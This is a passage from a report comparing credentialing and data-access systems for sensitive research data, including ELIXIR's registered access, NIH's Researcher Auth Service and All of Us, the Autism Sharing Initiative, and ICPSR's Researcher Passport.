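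The ELIXIR Beacon Network passes one query to many Beacons, and each one retrieves the researcher's visas from ELIXIR and checks them. The geneticist who wants to study responses to infection could use it to find which collections contain her rare variants before she applies for access. At a webinar that GA4GH summarised, Linden recommended registered-access Beacons for this purpose, as a lightweight way to learn more about a dataset.

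The geneticist still has to apply to a committee to analyse the sequences themselves. In GA4GH's *a new access tier for genomic and health related data*, Linden says that a researcher with verified status has "no lead-time" before starting work. That is true of data in the registered tier, which can include detailed summary statistics, but not of individual genomes that a committee controls. Registered access could save her from making a wasted application, but it wouldn't shorten the review of a useful one, which can take Solve-RD's committee eight weeks.

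Once the committee has approved the researcher and she has linked her archive account to her ELIXIR identity, ELIXIR's login can deliver the committee's permission to other services. CSC, a Finnish computing centre that holds copies of some of the archive's datasets, accepts permissions this way. In 2021 its sign-in page offered four options, but only the ELIXIR one delivered visas, so a researcher who chose her Finnish university's login would have reached the service without her permission to use the data. Linden and colleagues admit that this may be hard for users to understand.

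### The move to Life Science Login

ELIXIR is one of thirteen European research infrastructures in the life sciences, and many researchers use several of them. According to *Access and User Management System for Life Science* (2021), work on a shared login began in May 2016, before ELIXIR's own login had opened. By 2018 the infrastructures had agreed on what they needed and were working on a prototype, as *Common Authentication and Authorisation Service for Life Science Research* (2018) describes. The result is Life Science Login. ELIXIR now presents bona fide status as part of it, and researchers make their seven promises on its website.

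A service can accept Life Science Login without accepting bona fide researcher status as grounds for access. BioData.pt, a Portuguese organisation for biological data, uses the login for the restricted part of its website but admits only its own associates and ELIXIR members, so other bona fide researchers can prove their identity but cannot get in.

It is unclear whether vouching survived the move, or whether researchers could ever use it. In 2018 Linden and colleagues listed it as a working route. According to their 2021 report, which describes the software in some detail, ELIXIR had implemented it. Yet in January 2026 ELIXIR's own page still marked the application form as "coming soon". Perhaps developers built vouching for the old login and never made it available in the new one. The page may also be out of date, since it still has instructions to log in to ELIXIR. None of these sources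 gives the number of people who have obtained their status through a colleague, so there is evidence that the software existed but no evidence that anyone relied on it.

Doctoral students would lose most if the route were closed. Universities normally label students "member" rather than "faculty", so a university login doesn't confirm that they are researchers. Students would need an official at their university to add them by hand, if the university has appointed one.

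### How widely services used it

ELIXIR's login grew from 1,097 users and 36 connected services at the end of 2017 to 5,863 active users and 102 services three years later. Most of those services did not handle human genomes or other sensitive data, so they did not need a passport.

In 2021, Voisin and colleagues reported that 32 ELIXIR services, either in production or being tested, used access information from passports. Linden and colleagues counted only services in production and found six in August of that year. If the two counts date from about the same time, roughly four-fifths of the 32 were still being tested.

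The European Genome-Phenome Archive has 1,349 data access committees by Voisin and colleagues' count and 1,429 by Linden and colleagues', who also count 7,342 datasets. These committees grant permission for controlled data. A passport could carry their decisions, but the number of committees doesn't measure how many services accept bona fide status.

It is unclear how many services now accept the status. Neither source gives a count, and their figures are five years old. ELIXIR's page names one service as an example, the ELIXIR-Finland Beacon. There may be others, but one example is not much for a status that was supposed to spare researchers from registering with each service separately.

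### What "faculty" guarantees

The model's weak point is its reliance on the word "faculty". GA4GH has warned that institutions use the word differently, but ELIXIR's automatic route treats anyone whose institution labels them faculty as a bona fide researcher. In 2018, Linden and colleagues defined faculty as people who research or teach at their institution, and acknowledged that the exact definition "leaves some institutional freedom".

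The label can therefore admit people who aren't biomedical researchers. A lecturer who only teaches qualifies under that definition, and so does a professor of medieval history, because the label doesn't record anyone's subject. The only evidence that the professor works in biological or health research would be her own promise. A university could also label a full-time scientist as staff, and her login would then give her no status. Dyke and colleagues mention that a more specific label for biomedical researchers might help, but universities would have to agree to maintain it.

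A Beacon's operator can correct for some of this by using the visa's "by" field to refuse researchers who rely on vouching. But the visa doesn't record how a particular university decides who counts as faculty. The operator would have to ask each university, which would remove much of the benefit of a shared credential.

Dyke and colleagues say that, in their experience, deciding which institutions may confirm researchers is often more controversial than checking individuals. They note that the UK's login federation for research makes only minimal checks on the organisations that join it, and people who need genetic data work at private clinics, charities and primary care centres as well as universities. Dyke and colleagues call for standards for institutions but don't supply them.

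The harm from a wrong label is probably small now, because someone who shouldn't have the status gets more detailed answers from a search service, not a set of genomes. But Dyke and colleagues expect that registered access may eventually replace many controlled-access procedures, as experience shows how well it holds users to account. If it does, the same loose label would give access to much more sensitive data.

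The literature on registered access does not yet include that demonstration. Neither Dyke and colleagues in 2018 nor Linden and colleagues in 2021 report any audit of whether researchers keep their promises, or of whether the people universities call faculty do research. Without such an audit, the case for registered access is that researchers will mostly follow the rules when an institution has identified them and could discipline them. This is plausible, since most breaches by academic users seem to be mistakes.

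But enforcement is weak. Registered access involves no contract between the data holder and the researcher's institution. If she broke a promise, the data holder would probably complain to her employer and ask it to discipline her, as it might for plagiarism. If she had qualified through a colleague, there may be no institution to receive the complaint. The data holder would also have to discover the breach first. A Beacon can record her searches, but if she combined the answers with other data to identify a donor, she would do it on her own computer, where neither the Beacon nor ELIXIR could detect it.

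## Approvals across committees at NIH and in the Autism Sharing Initiative

Registered access works without project review, but committees still control the genomes and exomes that the geneticist wants. She would save the most time if one committee accepted another's approval in place of its own review. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has many committees and a shared system for passing on their decisions. That system lets a researcher use one approval on several computing platforms, but not with a second committee.

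### One approval, several platforms

dbGaP, the NIH archive in the geneticist's example, stores the decisions of committees at NIH's various institutes. Other services once had no good way to use those decisions. According to Internet2's *CIO Perspectives On Federatated Cybersecurity* (2023), several disconnected repositories each held their own copy of them. Researchers needed a separate account for each repository and had to sign in again and again.

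NIH responded with the Researcher Auth Service (RAS), a shared login that acts as a GA4GH broker. Voisin and colleagues describe dbGaP as its first source of visas. After a committee approves the geneticist's request, RAS can carry the approval from dbGaP to any connected platform she signs in to. In 2021 the platforms building this connection included NIH's Sequence Read Archive, Gen3 from the University of Chicago, Terra from the Broad Institute, and Seven Bridges.

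RAS has its own type of visa, which GA4GH lists in its registry of custom visas. It combines several dbGaP approvals and gives more detail about each. One signature covers them all, which should keep passports shorter. However, a platform that supports only GA4GH's five standard visa types can't use the RAS visa.

The connections took years to build. Terra began using RAS in March 2026 for AnVIL, a collection of genomic data that it hosts (*RAS Integration for AnVIL Data*, 2026). Before that, it relied on files from dbGaP, a method it calls "brittle, error-prone". For data in Gen3, a researcher links her accounts, and Terra then checks which datasets her current dbGaP approvals cover (Kiernan, *How to access controlled data on external servers (i.e., Gen3)*).

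RAS is likely to spread because NIH now requires it. Jacobs (2026), in *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards*, counts more than 40 repositories that NIH supports and for which an NIH body reviews requests. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) sets such repositories the target of eventually connecting to RAS and granting access based on GA4GH visas. Until then they may use simpler identity checks, such as confirming that the applicant and her institution's signing official have email addresses at the same institution. Jacobs does not say how many repositories have connected.

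Some repositories use RAS mainly as a login. FITBIR, which holds research data on traumatic brain injury, replaced its own passwords with RAS, according to NIH's *Researcher Auth Service (RAS)*. But under NIH's *FITBIR Data Access Request* (2026), applicants still have to upload a signed certification when they ask for an account. A researcher with a dbGaP approval for other data therefore has to submit the same FITBIR application as other applicants.

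### Common rules, separate decisions

According to Jacobs, an NIH working group found in 2021 that the committees and the bodies overseeing repositories had little contact with each other and no standard way to manage risk. The standards NIH (2025) issued in September are meant to give all these repositories the same procedures, but the rollout is behind schedule.

| Requirements | Deadline set in September 2025 | Deadline in Jacobs's April 2026 timetable |
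|---|---|---|
| Legal documentation and data access procedures | 1 November 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Data submission and security | 25 February 2026 | 1 April 2026 |
| Public information about data and its uses | 25 February 2026 | Autumn 2026 |

Under these standards an NIH committee must review every request before the researcher gets access. Each request must state the research objectives, the study design, the analysis plan and how the project fits the limits on the data's use. Approval lasts at most twelve months. To renew it, the researcher reports her progress, publications and any violations of the terms, and NIH confirms her identity again.

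Common questions could make mutual recognition easier, since a second committee would know what the first had asked. But the NIH guidebook's rules on requests and committees do not provide for one committee to accept another's answer. They even require some duplication within a single project. If the geneticist works with a colleague at another university, the two must submit separate requests with exactly the same title and research description, unless both researchers and both signing officials sign one request. Although the research is the same, each university has to promise to enforce the terms on its own staff.

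NIH also requires the applicant to be a permanent employee at the level of a professor or senior researcher, so postdoctoral researchers and students have to work under someone else's request. This resembles the "good professor" assumption that Desai and colleagues criticise, but NIH seems to have a different reason, which is to have one person who supervises the others on the request and can answer for what they do with the data.

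Some repositories now leave access decisions to another repository. ImmPort, an archive of immunology data, directs applicants for its controlled studies to AccessClinicalData@NIAID, another NIH repository. According to NIH, repositories for non-genomic data have also started using dbGaP's access system to meet the new standards. These arrangements reduce the number of systems a researcher has to learn, and perhaps the number of committees they have to apply to. They are not mutual recognition, because the repository hands over its review instead of accepting an approval that a committee gave for different data.

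### All of Us authorises the researcher

All of Us, a research programme that NIH supports, comes closer to trusting a person across many projects. It aims to enrol at least a million people in the United States, according to GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office. Researchers analyse the data on the programme's own online platform, the Researcher Workbench. All of Us Research Program's *How to Register* lists four steps:

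1. The researcher confirms that her institution has signed a data use and registration agreement with the programme.
2. She creates an account and proves her identity through Login.gov or ID.me, two identity services.
3. She completes training in responsible research, with extra training for the controlled tier.
4. She signs a code of conduct for data users.

None of these steps involves reviewing a particular project. According to a guide from Nova Southeastern University, a researcher writes a research use statement when she creates a workspace, where she analyses the data. This order suggests that All of Us authorises the researcher first and does not make her wait for a committee to approve each study. If so, she would need a new workspace and a new statement for a second study, but would not need to be vetted again.

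This model depends heavily on the institution's agreement. According to *The Data Use and Registration Agreement (DURA) Process*, from the All of Us Research Program, some agreements give all of an institution's registered researchers access to the registered tier, and others cover both tiers. Some institutions instead require a separate agreement for each researcher, which brings back much of the repeated paperwork.

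The agreement is also the least predictable part of the wait. Signing times vary, according to All of Us Research Program's *How to Obtain a DURA with All of Us*, and the programme reminds the institution's signing official every two weeks. Researchers receive registration instructions within about two business days of the signature. The Yale School of Public Health tells its researchers to expect one to two weeks for their applications, or longer when many people are applying for grants. That is probably faster than dbGaP, where a committee typically takes several weeks, but Yale's figure is for a university that already has an agreement.

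Once a year, the researcher takes refresher training, accepts the code of conduct again, and confirms her contact details and institution, according to the All of Us Research Program's *Registration & Account Questions*. She receives no credential she could show to another archive. All of Us can offer this single authorisation because one programme holds all the data and sets all the terms.

If nobody reviews projects beforehand, the programme has to rely more on monitoring. Digital Health Insights reports that an audit recommended a technical barrier, or a substitute, to stop people downloading restricted data. NIH replied that it had already improved its monitoring of high-risk user behaviour. The recommendation suggests that keeping the analysis on the programme's platform had not fully prevented people from taking data out.

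Reviewing projects in advance does not guarantee compliance either. GAO reports that NIH confirmed violations involving its genomic data between July 2018 and May 2024, including research outside the approved request and access by unapproved people. NIH learned of violations from progress reports, self-reports and whistleblowers. It did not proactively audit security measures such as encryption, so it may have missed others. A committee can approve a sound project without finding out what the researcher does with the data. GAO's findings do not show whether All of Us's approach is safer or riskier, but they weaken the claim that committee review keeps data safe.

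### The Autism Sharing Initiative's plan

The Autism Sharing Initiative went further than NIH and planned for its members to accept each other's approvals. Researchers had collected many autism datasets, but each had its own software and authorisation rules, according to GA4GH's *new driver project aims to expand data sharing to accelerate autism research*. The initiative set out to solve this problem and became a GA4GH partner project in 2019. The software company DNAstack led it, and its members included the charity Autism Speaks, the drug company Roche and the Ontario Brain Institute, according to *European Autism GEnomics Registry (EAGER)*. The data would stay with the institutions that held it, and approved researchers would search and analyse it through a shared network.

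Voisin and colleagues describe a plan in which each member would issue visas to researchers its own committee had approved, and other members could accept those visas as grounds for access to their own data. Suppose Autism Speaks had approved a researcher to use MSSNG, its collection of thousands of genomes from families affected by autism. A hospital in the network could treat that approval as sufficient for its own genomes, accept it only for less sensitive data, or ignore it. The members would agree beforehand on whose approvals would count for which data, and software would enforce the agreement.

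This would be full mutual recognition, because the hospital's committee would not review the project again. It would also deal with the question of trust that GA4GH's standard leaves open, at least for a small group of institutions that study the same subject.

By 2021, only part of this was working. Autism Speaks had used passports for MSSNG since 2019, but only to carry its own approvals between parts of its system. Voisin and colleagues described members' recognition of each other's approvals as still to come.

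There is no good evidence that any member of the Autism Sharing Initiative ever granted access on the basis of another member's approval. Digital Supercluster's *Autism Sharing Initiative*, a page that the project's Canadian funder updated in January 2025, reports that the project built the network and encouraged members to align their policies. Several partners had connected their data or planned to. The page does not mention members relying on each other's approvals, although this was perhaps the most original part of the plan and a funder would have good reason to advertise it. *Autism data sharing*, a 2026 review, still describes shorter access procedures as something such networks "could" bring.

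Members may have recognised a few approvals without publicising them. But they also had an easier option, since a hospital can connect its database to a network and still approve every user itself. It then benefits from joint analysis without having to defend another committee's decision if something goes wrong.

### A lighter second review

GA4GH has considered a less ambitious version. Voisin and colleagues say GA4GH would investigate whether a committee could use visas to see which permissions other committees had already granted to a project. The committee could then choose a lighter review if another had approved the same project for data with similar terms. It would still make the final decision, so it would have less reason to fear blame.

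The committees would use the Data Use Ontology, a set of standard codes for the uses a dataset permits, to judge whether terms are similar. One code might allow any health research, and another only research on one disease. Suppose the exomes from Solve-RD and a dataset at dbGaP both permitted general health research. The dbGaP committee could take Solve-RD's approval as evidence that the geneticist's project qualified, and spend its time on any conditions specific to its own data.

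The standard visa does not include the proposal, so the second committee would need a copy and some assurance that the geneticist had not changed it since the first committee approved it.

If she described her project in the same codes, software could check each proposed use against the permitted ones without relying on the first committee, and flag any conflict for a person to examine. This could standardise the part of the review that matches a project to the data's terms. NIH's committees also receive the study design and analysis plan, but software couldn't determine from the codes whether those make sense, or whether a researcher had described her project accurately.

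Voisin and colleagues also suggest a new visa to reduce a separate delay, the wait for an institution's signature. A signing official could state once that a senior researcher may sign data agreements on the institution's behalf. Committees that accepted the visa would not have to wait for the official to sign each request. In a GA4GH webinar, Voisin described the broader aim as letting committees concentrate on the research while passports handle roles, affiliations and signatures. This aim seems more achievable than mutual recognition, because no committee would have to accept another's judgement about a project.

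### When a government changes the rules

Sharing approvals more widely also means that one policy change can end more of them at once. On 2 April 2025, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela would lose access to its controlled-access repositories two days later. A spokesperson quoted in Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* said NIH was also ending ongoing projects in those countries. The repositories covered subjects from cancer and Alzheimer's disease to adolescent brain development.

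The notice cites national security rules, not misuse of data by any researcher. A project that a committee had approved the month before was no longer allowed because of where the institution was. A record of the researcher's identity, training or good conduct could not have changed that.

A credential system has to handle rules that nobody foresaw when it issued the credential. An affiliation visa names an institution, so a platform would have to look up the institution's country before applying a ban like this one. The NIH guidebook now tells repositories to log each user's country, which they take from the access request.

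A shared service such as RAS should make a ban easier to enforce. If NIH withdraws an approval in dbGaP, connected platforms will no longer find it when they next check. If each repository keeps its own copy of the approvals, staff there have to remove the approval themselves and may miss someone. However, a mistaken withdrawal would also reach every connected platform, which is a risk for researchers.

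NIH's September 2025 standards required repositories to enforce the ban immediately. In December, NIH (2025) proposed extending the ban to other controlled-access repositories that share human data from NIH-supported research, and it invited comments until 18 March 2026. The draft policy would also require controlled access for newly shared genomic data. Open sharing would be allowed only if participants had explicitly agreed to it and the risk was very low, or if federal law or an international agreement provided for it.

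The draft also rules out repositories that only ask users to register, since a controlled-access repository would have to review requests before granting them. ELIXIR's form of registered access would therefore probably not be enough for individual genomes from NIH-supported research, however carefully ELIXIR checked that users were researchers. Dyke and colleagues expected registered access to replace many committees' procedures over time, but NIH's proposal would require advance review for more data.

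## ICPSR's Researcher Passport

In 2018 ICPSR, the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research, proposed a credential called the Researcher Passport. A central body would vet each researcher once, and every data holder would still make its own decision about her project. This was less demanding than the Autism Sharing Initiative's plan, in which members would accept each other's approvals of projects. In 2026 the name mainly refers to the account that people use to log in to ICPSR's website, and researchers who want restricted data still file a full application.

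ICPSR is based at the University of Michigan. *Privacy Impact Assessments for Digital Repositories* (Mhaidli, Cundiff and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the world's largest archive of digital social and behavioural science data, with more than 10,000 collections. Most are open to the public, but more than 1,500 datasets are restricted.

### The 2018 plan

King (2017) described the project's aim as a widely accepted credential that would open restricted datasets at several institutions without a slow approval process at each. In May 2018 Levenstein, Tyler and Davidson Bleckman published the plan in a white paper, *The Researcher Passport*. Margaret Levenstein was ICPSR's director. They made three recommendations:

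- Archives should agree on common terms for how sensitive data are, and on minimum criteria for the researchers who may use each level.
- A central body that the research community recognises should issue passports. Each would record a researcher's training and verified facts about her, such as her degrees, employer, citizenship status and country of residence.
- Data holders should issue visas, each of which would let a passport holder use particular datasets for one project and for a set period.

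In ICPSR's system, a visa is always a permission to use data, whereas GA4GH also uses the word for statements about a researcher's job or status. Old visas would stay on the passport as a record of how the researcher had used restricted data before.

*Researcher Credentialing for Administrative Data* (Tyler, Davidson Bleckman and Levenstein, 2018) explained how the passport and visa would work together. The central issuer verifies the researcher's identity and gives her a passport marked with a security level. When she asks a repository for data, it reviews her request, considers how sensitive the data are, and issues a visa if it approves.

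| Security level | Data it covers |
|---|---|
| Low | No identifiable information, generally open to the public |
| Moderate | Not fully anonymised, with a non-trivial risk |
| High | Not anonymised, but without direct identifiers |
| Highest | Direct identifiers, such as names, that require special handling |

The level on a passport would mark the most sensitive data for which its holder could get a streamlined review, but would not by itself grant access to any data. A sociologist with a "moderate" passport would get a quicker review for a survey at that level, but a repository would examine her more closely if she asked for a file with names and addresses.

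A single issuer would have avoided much of GA4GH's trouble with trust between pairs of organisations, because each repository would have had only one issuer to assess. But a mistake by that issuer would affect every repository that relied on it.

### What 23 repositories asked for

The plan was based on a study by Allison Tyler, a doctoral student at Michigan and a member of the project team. In *Facilitating Access to Restricted Data*, Tyler (2020) examined 23 repositories in five countries. She collected more than 355 documents, including application forms, data use agreements and descriptions of security levels. She also reports nine interviews with repository staff, though the team's slides from November 2018 list 13.

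Tyler counted how many repositories explicitly stated each requirement.

| Requirement | Repositories (of 23) |
|---|---|
| Name | 18 |
| Institutional affiliation | 18 |
| Statement of purpose | 15 |
| Role at the institution | 14 |
| Signed data use agreement | 13 |
| Country of residence | 10 |
| Data security plan | 8 |
| Supervisor's details | 7 |
| Extra training | 6 |
| Ethics review | 6 |
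| CV | 3 |

No requirement was universal. The *IDCC19 collaborative session notes*, from a 2019 conference where Tyler presented the study, list as one of the study's surprises that five repositories did not require a name. Those five probably learned applicants' names some other way, since the study counted only requirements that a repository had spelled out.

Checking identity was still the most consistent part of the process. Staff typically looked applicants up on their institution's website and compared their name, email address and role with those on the application. One interviewee said that someone who claimed to be at the University of Michigan, but gave a Gmail address and could not be found there, would not get the data. A central issuer could check each applicant's identity once for all repositories.

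Training was much less consistent. Nearly all the interviewees thought that researchers should learn how to protect confidential data, but only six repositories required any extra training. Four required training in privacy and confidentiality, two in information security, two in disclosure control and two in responsible data use. An interviewee whose repository left training to the leaders of research projects admitted that this was "not working as well as one might hope". Pienta, Jang and Levenstein point out that even well-intentioned scholars are short of time and under pressure to publish quickly, so legal rules alone may not be enough to protect data.

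This weakens the case for including training in a passport, at least as a way to save time, because 17 of the 23 repositories didn't ask researchers to take a course. A training certificate might still make those repositories more willing to trust a researcher. Tyler found that staff took some comfort from knowing that an applicant had at least seen the material.

Repositories also reviewed the project, though narrowly. One interviewee's repository asked whether its data could help answer the research question, but not whether the question was a good one. The passport would have left this check, and the resulting visa, to each repository.

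### Four kinds of trust

To explain how repositories reach a decision about a person, Tyler adapted a model of how companies come to trust each other while negotiating international joint ventures. Her version has four kinds of trust:

| Kind of trust | What the repository expects of the researcher | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Promissory | She will keep to agreements | Signed data use agreements |
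| Experience | She knows how to do responsible, ethical research | Degree, post and earlier use of restricted data |
| Competence | She has absorbed the habits of confidentiality | Completed training |
| Goodwill | She will behave honourably when nobody is watching | Reputation and record of handling data |

A new applicant has no record, so the repository relies on her promises, experience and training. Once she has completed a project without a breach, her record matters more than her qualifications. Each further project adds to that record, and mishandling data damages it.

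Researchers build a separate track record at each repository, so a sociologist who has finished three projects at one archive is a new applicant at the next and has to start again with promises and qualifications. The visas on her passport would let the second archive see her earlier projects.

But the second archive would also need to know what the first archive's approval meant. If only the second requires training, the first's approval doesn't show that she meets the second's standard. Tyler and her colleagues found that "restricted" was a common label for both moderate-risk and high-risk data, so a record that she had used restricted data properly could refer to a lightly protected survey or to something much more sensitive. The white paper therefore put common terms before the passport.

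Tyler's category of experience also brings back the "good professor" assumption. In her example, a repository would trust a tenured professor with 15 years' experience more than an undergraduate who had never used restricted data. The example combines academic rank with experience of restricted data, and only the experience shows how someone has handled confidential files. A passport that listed earlier projects would let an archive separate the two.

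Tyler's study describes how staff said they made decisions. It did not test whether the people they trusted later behaved better than those they refused. She also warns that 23 repositories are a very small fraction of the world's repositories, and that privacy law differs too much between countries for one set of identity criteria to suit every country.

### When one archive warns the others

Some archives did already tell each other about researchers who committed breaches. An interviewee who had worked at a research data centre in Germany told Tyler that whenever a breach occurred, all the other such centres in the country would by default get an email with the researcher's name and an account of what had happened.

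This is one person's recollection, and it leaves out how often such emails went round, whether the researcher could reply, and how long the other centres held the breach against her. Still, it suggests that archives may share bad news about researchers more readily than good news. This is probably because they fear blame, which is also why they repeat each other's checks. An archive that acts on an exaggerated warning runs little risk of blame, since the researcher is the one harmed.

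The Researcher Passport was supposed to show breaches of data use agreements as well as completed projects. It would have made a record of a breach much harder for a researcher to escape.

### What a central record exposes

Mhaidli and colleagues studied this danger in a privacy impact assessment, a method for tracing what information a system holds, working out how it could harm people, and proposing remedies. They used the Passport and interviewed 15 people, including ICPSR staff, possible users, and specialists in privacy and freedom of information. The Passport was then a prototype. People could create a passport and ICPSR's staff could view it, but it did not yet give access to any data.

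The passport would contain a researcher's education, training, employer and past datasets. The system also recorded details of each data request, including the researcher's email address, approximate location, IP address, browser and operating system, the files downloaded, and the time. ICPSR protected the database with a password but had not encrypted it. Marketing, customer service and IT staff could see passport information. Each member institution's representative could see records of requests, and Mhaidli and colleagues presumed that representatives would also be able to see the passports of researchers at their own institutions.

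Mhaidli and colleagues mention twelve risk scenarios in their text, but their table lists thirteen. Ten of these concern direct harm to researchers or to the people in the data.

| What could go wrong | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| An archive unfairly refuses a researcher because of a past breach | Moderate | Moderate |
| A rival sees which data she is using and publishes first | Moderate | High |
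| An employer or collaborator holds a recorded breach against her | Low | Moderate |
| Someone targets her for working with politically charged data | Low | High |
| An error on the passport leads to a wrong decision | Low | High |
| A numerical trust score misjudges her | Moderate | Moderate |
| A reviewer who knows her lets that affect the decision | Low | High |
| A reviewer is biased for or against a group she belongs to | Moderate | High |
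| An attacker uses the stored records to steal data from her computer | Low | High |
| Someone steals or borrows a passport to get data | Low | High |

The remaining three scenarios concern trust in ICPSR. Researchers might dislike how ICPSR used their information or the lack of a time limit on storing it, and ICPSR might use passport information to gain an advantage over other repositories. All these ratings are the assessors' judgements, not measured frequencies.

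The numerical score was only a proposal. It would have combined a researcher's credentials and past use of data, and a higher score would have given access to more sensitive datasets. Mhaidli and colleagues feared that reviewers would defer to the number and overlook other information about the applicant.

They proposed 17 remedies and recommended that ICPSR adopt five directly:

- require a second proof of identity at login, in addition to a password;
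- encrypt the database;
- let researchers choose which parts of their passports to share;
- prepare a plan for what to do if passport data leaks;
- publish clear policies on how ICPSR uses, stores and keeps the data.

Researchers would have no choice about sharing with the staff who review applications, because they could otherwise hide a breach that the staff need to know about.

Other remedies dealt with fairness. Researchers could add a comment to a recorded breach, for example to explain that they had lost a laptop, not sold a dataset. They could ask for corrections, receive reasons for a refusal and appeal to another reviewer. ICPSR could also test its reviewers with pairs of fake passports that differed in only one detail, such as whether the name was male or female.

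Some of these protections work against the purpose of the credential. One would let researchers delete the record of their past dataset use after perhaps five years. This would protect someone who had worked on a controversial subject, but it would also erase what is, in Tyler's model, the best evidence of goodwill. A passport might instead record that a researcher had completed five projects without a breach, but not name the datasets. An archive would then know less about whether her experience was relevant, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff.

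Hiding applicants' names from reviewers has a similar drawback. It would reduce favouritism, but staff commonly use names to check that applicants work where they claim to. They could skip this check only if they trusted the passport's issuer to have done it.

Mhaidli and colleagues left ICPSR to decide what a passport should record about past breaches, and whether researchers could make amends for them, delete old records, or opt out of features such as automated decisions. The US National Science Foundation funded their assessment under the same grant that supported the Passport's development. Mhaidli and colleagues still reported an unencrypted database, so the shared funding doesn't seem to have softened their findings much.

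### From credential to login

The Institute for Social Research's *Report details progress on new researcher credentialing system* (2018) announced a pilot for that autumn. According to Tyler, the first phase of software development finished in 2018, and people with an account in ICPSR's older login system, MyData, could apply for a basic passport. The team planned to spend the rest of 2019 on the parts that would have made the passport a credential, including ways to verify identity information and match passports to data restrictions.

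That work also included Open Badges, a format for digital certificates that record achievements such as completing a course. The Institute for Social Research's *Open Badge project boosts push for research credentials you can see* describes them as verifiable and portable credentials that researchers could show to data providers.

By September 2023 the emphasis had changed. ICPSR's presentation *Researcher Passport* (2023) introduced the Passport as a new way to log in, and described sharing verified credentials and applying more easily for restricted data as future uses.

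ICPSR replaced MyData with the Researcher Passport as its general login in early 2024. But in the launch notice, ICPSR told restricted-data users, the people the Passport was originally for, to keep using MyData "for now".

ICPSR's *April 2024 Minutes* (2025) record about 45,000 passports since the launch. This figure counts all accounts, whether or not anyone had vetted their holders. According to ICPSR's *What is Researcher Passport?*, the Passport is a "user registration and authentication system", and people can open an account with a personal email address. They can also log in to ICPSR through Google, LinkedIn or ORCID. Someone who uses several of these with different email addresses ends up with several profiles. This is only a nuisance in a login, but it would be a serious flaw if the Passport were used as a lasting record of a person's conduct.

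A researcher can instead create her account through her university. According to ICPSR, she signs in on the university's page and then confirms her email address through a link. This gives some evidence of her affiliation, but no evidence of her training or of how she has handled data.

The table compares the 2018 plan with what ICPSR's public pages showed in mid-2026.

| Planned function | Position in 2026 |
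|---|---|
| Verified identity and qualifications | University login can support an affiliation, but applicants for restricted data still supply their details for staff to review |
| Security levels for researchers | ICPSR's description of the Passport mentions none |
| Visas for particular data | ICPSR grants permission through its ordinary application systems |
| History of past use | ICPSR's description of the Passport mentions none |
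| Acceptance by other archives | No published example, although ICPSR stated in 2024 that it aimed for the Passport to work with other platforms |

Levels and visas would change how researchers apply for data, so ICPSR would probably have told applicants if it had introduced them. It may still have built or tested more than it advertises.

### What applicants still have to do

Restricted-data applicants can now use their Passport account to reach the application system, which ICPSR calls IDARS. After that, they face much the same checks as before. For data that a researcher will download, ICPSR asks for:

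- the lead researcher's contact details and employer, and usually a doctorate or a law or medical degree;
- the names and employers of everyone who will use the data, and the make and model of their computers;
- a description of the research and the reasons it needs these data;
- a data security plan;
- an agreement signed by the researcher and by a legal representative of her institution;
- proof of ethics approval or of an exemption.

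ICPSR generally approves an application two to four weeks after the researcher submits it, depending on how many corrections it needs. Staff assess her security measures but do not judge whether the research question is valid.

Some data never leave ICPSR's servers, and researchers analyse them through a remote desktop called the Virtual Data Enclave (VDE). At DSDR, one of ICPSR's archives, every member of the team must sign a confidentiality pledge, give the exact address and room where they will work, and pass a short quiz. If researchers at two universities collaborate, each university needs its own agreement. ICPSR's *The VDE Application Process* estimates that approval takes about a week, but warns that applicants rarely complete everything correctly the first time and that initial rejection is common.

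The Passport seems to save researchers little work even between ICPSR's own archives. SOMAR, its archive of social media data, tells applicants to open a free account on Jira, a separate service for managing requests. To use data in SOMAR's enclave, the lead researcher must upload a CV, state her highest degree, link to a page that proves her affiliation (a LinkedIn profile doesn't count), and give examples of her experience with sensitive data.

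Some things do carry over at SOMAR, which uses ICPSR's training video and quiz. An applicant who already has working credentials for SOMAR's enclave does not have to give her date of birth and phone number or confirm her training again, but this exemption comes from her enclave account, not from her Passport.

SOMAR also works with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on a collection of public posts called the Meta Content Library. Researchers apply to Meta and choose whether to work in its computing environment or in SOMAR's enclave. For this one collection, SOMAR relies on an approval decision made elsewhere, but it requires additional information from approved researchers who choose its enclave.

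A shared application form can also reduce repeated paperwork. ResearchDataGov is an online portal where researchers can request restricted data from US statistical agencies. ICPSR launched its third version in early 2024. The Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *ResearchDataGov (RDG)* says the portal covers 16 agencies and uses a standardised application process. Like NIH's common rules, the portal doesn't require any agency to accept another's judgement.

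### Why the plan fell short

ICPSR's *From Plan to Reality* (2024) describes the outcome as progress. It restates the goal of a digital identity that captures and verifies what data holders need to know, then presents the new login as one of the project's results. It doesn't discuss the levels or visas, so any explanation for their absence has to come from other evidence.

The best-supported explanation is that the work is unfinished. ICPSR treated the login as an early stage in its 2023 and 2024 statements, and its *The Research Data Ecosystem* still lists the Passport among tools that a larger rebuilding project "will introduce". The University of Michigan won funding for that project in 2022. The completed platform will include only a small set of ICPSR's existing data, according to the Institute for Social Research's *Research Infrastructure*. It makes sense to build a login before the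 functions that depend on it, but eight years have passed since the white paper, and ICPSR's pages give no date for the remaining functions.

There is also good evidence that other archives resisted, at least when the team was designing the Passport. Tyler and colleagues reported that repositories were unwilling to accept other institutions' identity checks, and linked this to the repositories' inconsistent criteria and terms. Better software would not have removed that reluctance. But resistance elsewhere can't explain why ICPSR's own archives still ask a researcher for her affiliation and CV.

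Three further explanations are inferences, because none of these sources gives them as reasons for the gap.

Privacy concerns may have slowed the project. A history of each researcher's datasets and breaches was central to the plan, but it also caused many of the risks that Mhaidli and colleagues identified. ICPSR would have had good reason to postpone the history until it had settled the questions they raised.

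Other archives may also have hesitated to rely on a credential from an institution that competes with them for data and users. Mhaidli and colleagues saw an unfair advantage for ICPSR as a risk to trust in the Passport. Other archives might have accepted a credential from an independent issuer more readily, but that issuer would have needed funding.

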